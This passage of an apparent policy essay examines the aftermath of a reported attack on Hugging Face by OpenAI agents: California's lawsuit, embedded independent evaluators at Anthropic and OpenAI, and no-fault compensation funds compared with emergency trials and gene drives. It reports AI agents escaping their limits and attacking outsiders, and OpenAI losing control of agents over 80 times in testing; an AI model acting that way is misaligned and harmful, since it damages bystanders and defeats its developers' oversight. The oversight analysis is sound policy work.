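METR also acknowledged that if an investigator is too harsh, the next company may not invite anyone, a problem that affects all voluntary investigations. It stood by its conclusions, but said this concern had influenced some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings. Making this a legal duty would remove most of the pressure on investigators to stay on good terms with companies.

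### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI surrender any profits from the practices he considers unlawful. He also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably interferes with rights the whole public shares. A public nuisance claim suits risks to bystanders because a state can bring it without first identifying each person in danger.

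The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state says OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet decided whether these claims are true.

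OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the suit singles it out for a problem found at "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This objection could backfire, because if every laboratory knew that agents sometimes escape their limits, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen this escape.

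OpenAI has a better point about fairness. A company that reports its incidents gives prosecutors material that a secretive rival withholds, and may end up worse off for it. A legislature could address this by requiring every developer to report and punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. It should not offer immunity for harm to outsiders, since that would let a developer escape liability to a victim by filing a report.

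Other states have also acted. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena about the company's oversight and safeguards. Prosecutors used these powers only after the attack. OpenAI chose to slow its work after the attack, but nobody outside the company could have required it to do so in July.

### Evaluators inside the companies

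After the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, explained why in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had often tested only the finished model shortly before its release. Such testing could not have caught the attack, which happened much earlier in development.

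Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR in October. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a lot, and a data monitoring committee is a useful comparison.

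| | Access | Publication | What the company can remove | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Running results for each group of patients | Advises privately; the researchers publish after the trial | Nothing from the committee's advice | Recommends; the FDA or a review board can halt the trial |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Publishes its conclusions without a company veto | Certain sensitive information | None announced |
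| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | None announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | None announced; can complain to a board committee |

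Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions. An earlier assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives some evidence that this independence is worth having. METR disagreed with the company in public even though Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could also tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. Disclosed redaction is much better than silent redaction, although readers still can't check the missing evidence.

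OpenAI's scheme is more restrictive than the employee-like access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read the company's internal chat. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees are the people who help evaluators find their blind spots.

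Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and thinks people should welcome the programme but make clear that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement, and readers will need that explanation to judge how far to trust a clean report.

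The restriction on internal-only models is the most worrying of these terms. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased internal model from OpenAI. Under Transluce's agreement, an evaluator who found the same behaviour in such a model could tell the company but not the public. OpenAI may have good commercial reasons for the restriction, but the people at risk from an internal test are outside the company.

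The announced terms don't give any evaluator the power to halt anything. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right about the authority, since a bank can't remove its supervisor. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, because outsiders now learn things they previously couldn't find out.

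Evaluators don't necessarily need the power to give orders, which a data monitoring committee doesn't have either, as long as they report to someone who does. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI has said this committee can delay a release. This is a real safeguard, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and delaying a release would not have stopped an attack that came from an internal test. It would be better if an evaluator's warning automatically paused the activity for a few days and went to a public authority, which could extend the pause. The company could dispute the warning while the agents were switched off.

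### Paying people who are harmed

Stopping a trial protects future patients but doesn't help those already injured, and American rules don't require the sponsor of an emergency trial to compensate them. When researchers seek consent to a trial with more than minimal risk, they must say whether compensation for injury is available, though they don't have to offer any. EFIC patients are enrolled without consent, so they have no chance to refuse those terms.

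The patient's family can sue, but a court will usually ask whether the treatment more likely than not caused the death. The blood-substitute trials show how awkward that is. If the DCLHb figures reflect its true effect, then of the 46 per cent who died, 17 per cent would have died anyway, so the chance that the product caused a particular death was:

(46 − 17) / 46 ≈ 63 per cent

For PolyHeme, the same sum is:

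(13.4 − 9.6) / 13.4 ≈ 28 per cent

On these figures alone, every DCLHb family could win its case and every PolyHeme family would lose, even if PolyHeme had killed more than a dozen people. A no-fault fund avoids this by paying for serious injuries that a trial may have caused, without requiring proof of negligence. EFIC patients take a risk for others without being asked, so they have an unusually strong claim to such a fund.

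Proof is even harder with mosquitoes, because a villager who catches malaria after a release might have caught it anyway, and nobody can trace the bite. The international Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol requires member countries to make those responsible for modified organisms respond if the organisms damage biodiversity, but it largely leaves compensation for individuals to national law. A fund for a drive that crosses a border would have to exist before the release and cover people in both countries. It could help villages as well as pay individuals, for example by providing extra bed nets and treatment if malaria rose unexpectedly.

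A victim's chance of compensation for harm done with AI depends on who did the damage. Hugging Face knew whose agents had attacked it and could ask OpenAI to pay. A clinic that loses its records to a criminal is in a much weaker position, because it may never learn who attacked it or with which model unless a developer that hosts the model has logs. Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender profits, which would punish the company but wouldn't in itself compensate any victim.

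The arithmetic from PolyHeme applies here too. If AI raises the number of successful attacks on clinics from 100 a year to 140, it causes 40 of them. But the chance that AI caused the attack on any one clinic is only 40 in 140, or 29 per cent, so all 140 clinics could lose in court.

| | Who could pay | Main obstacle for the injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency trials | The sponsor, its insurer or a no-fault fund | The patient was already likely to die |
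| Gene drive mosquitoes | The project's funders, through a fund set up before release | Nobody can trace an infection to a released insect |
| Frontier AI | The developer, or a fund that all large developers pay into | The attacker and the model may be unknown |

A shared fund would let developers pay for the 40 extra attacks without anyone having to identify which attacks those were. It could cover 29 per cent of each clinic's loss, or pay more to small clinics and nothing to large banks. Developers would object that they were paying for other people's crimes, and that careful companies would subsidise careless ones. The second objection is more serious, and the fund could meet it by charging more for models with higher danger ratings and weaker safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model should pay its share before publishing, because copies of the model will still be in use if the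 company goes bankrupt, as Northfield did.
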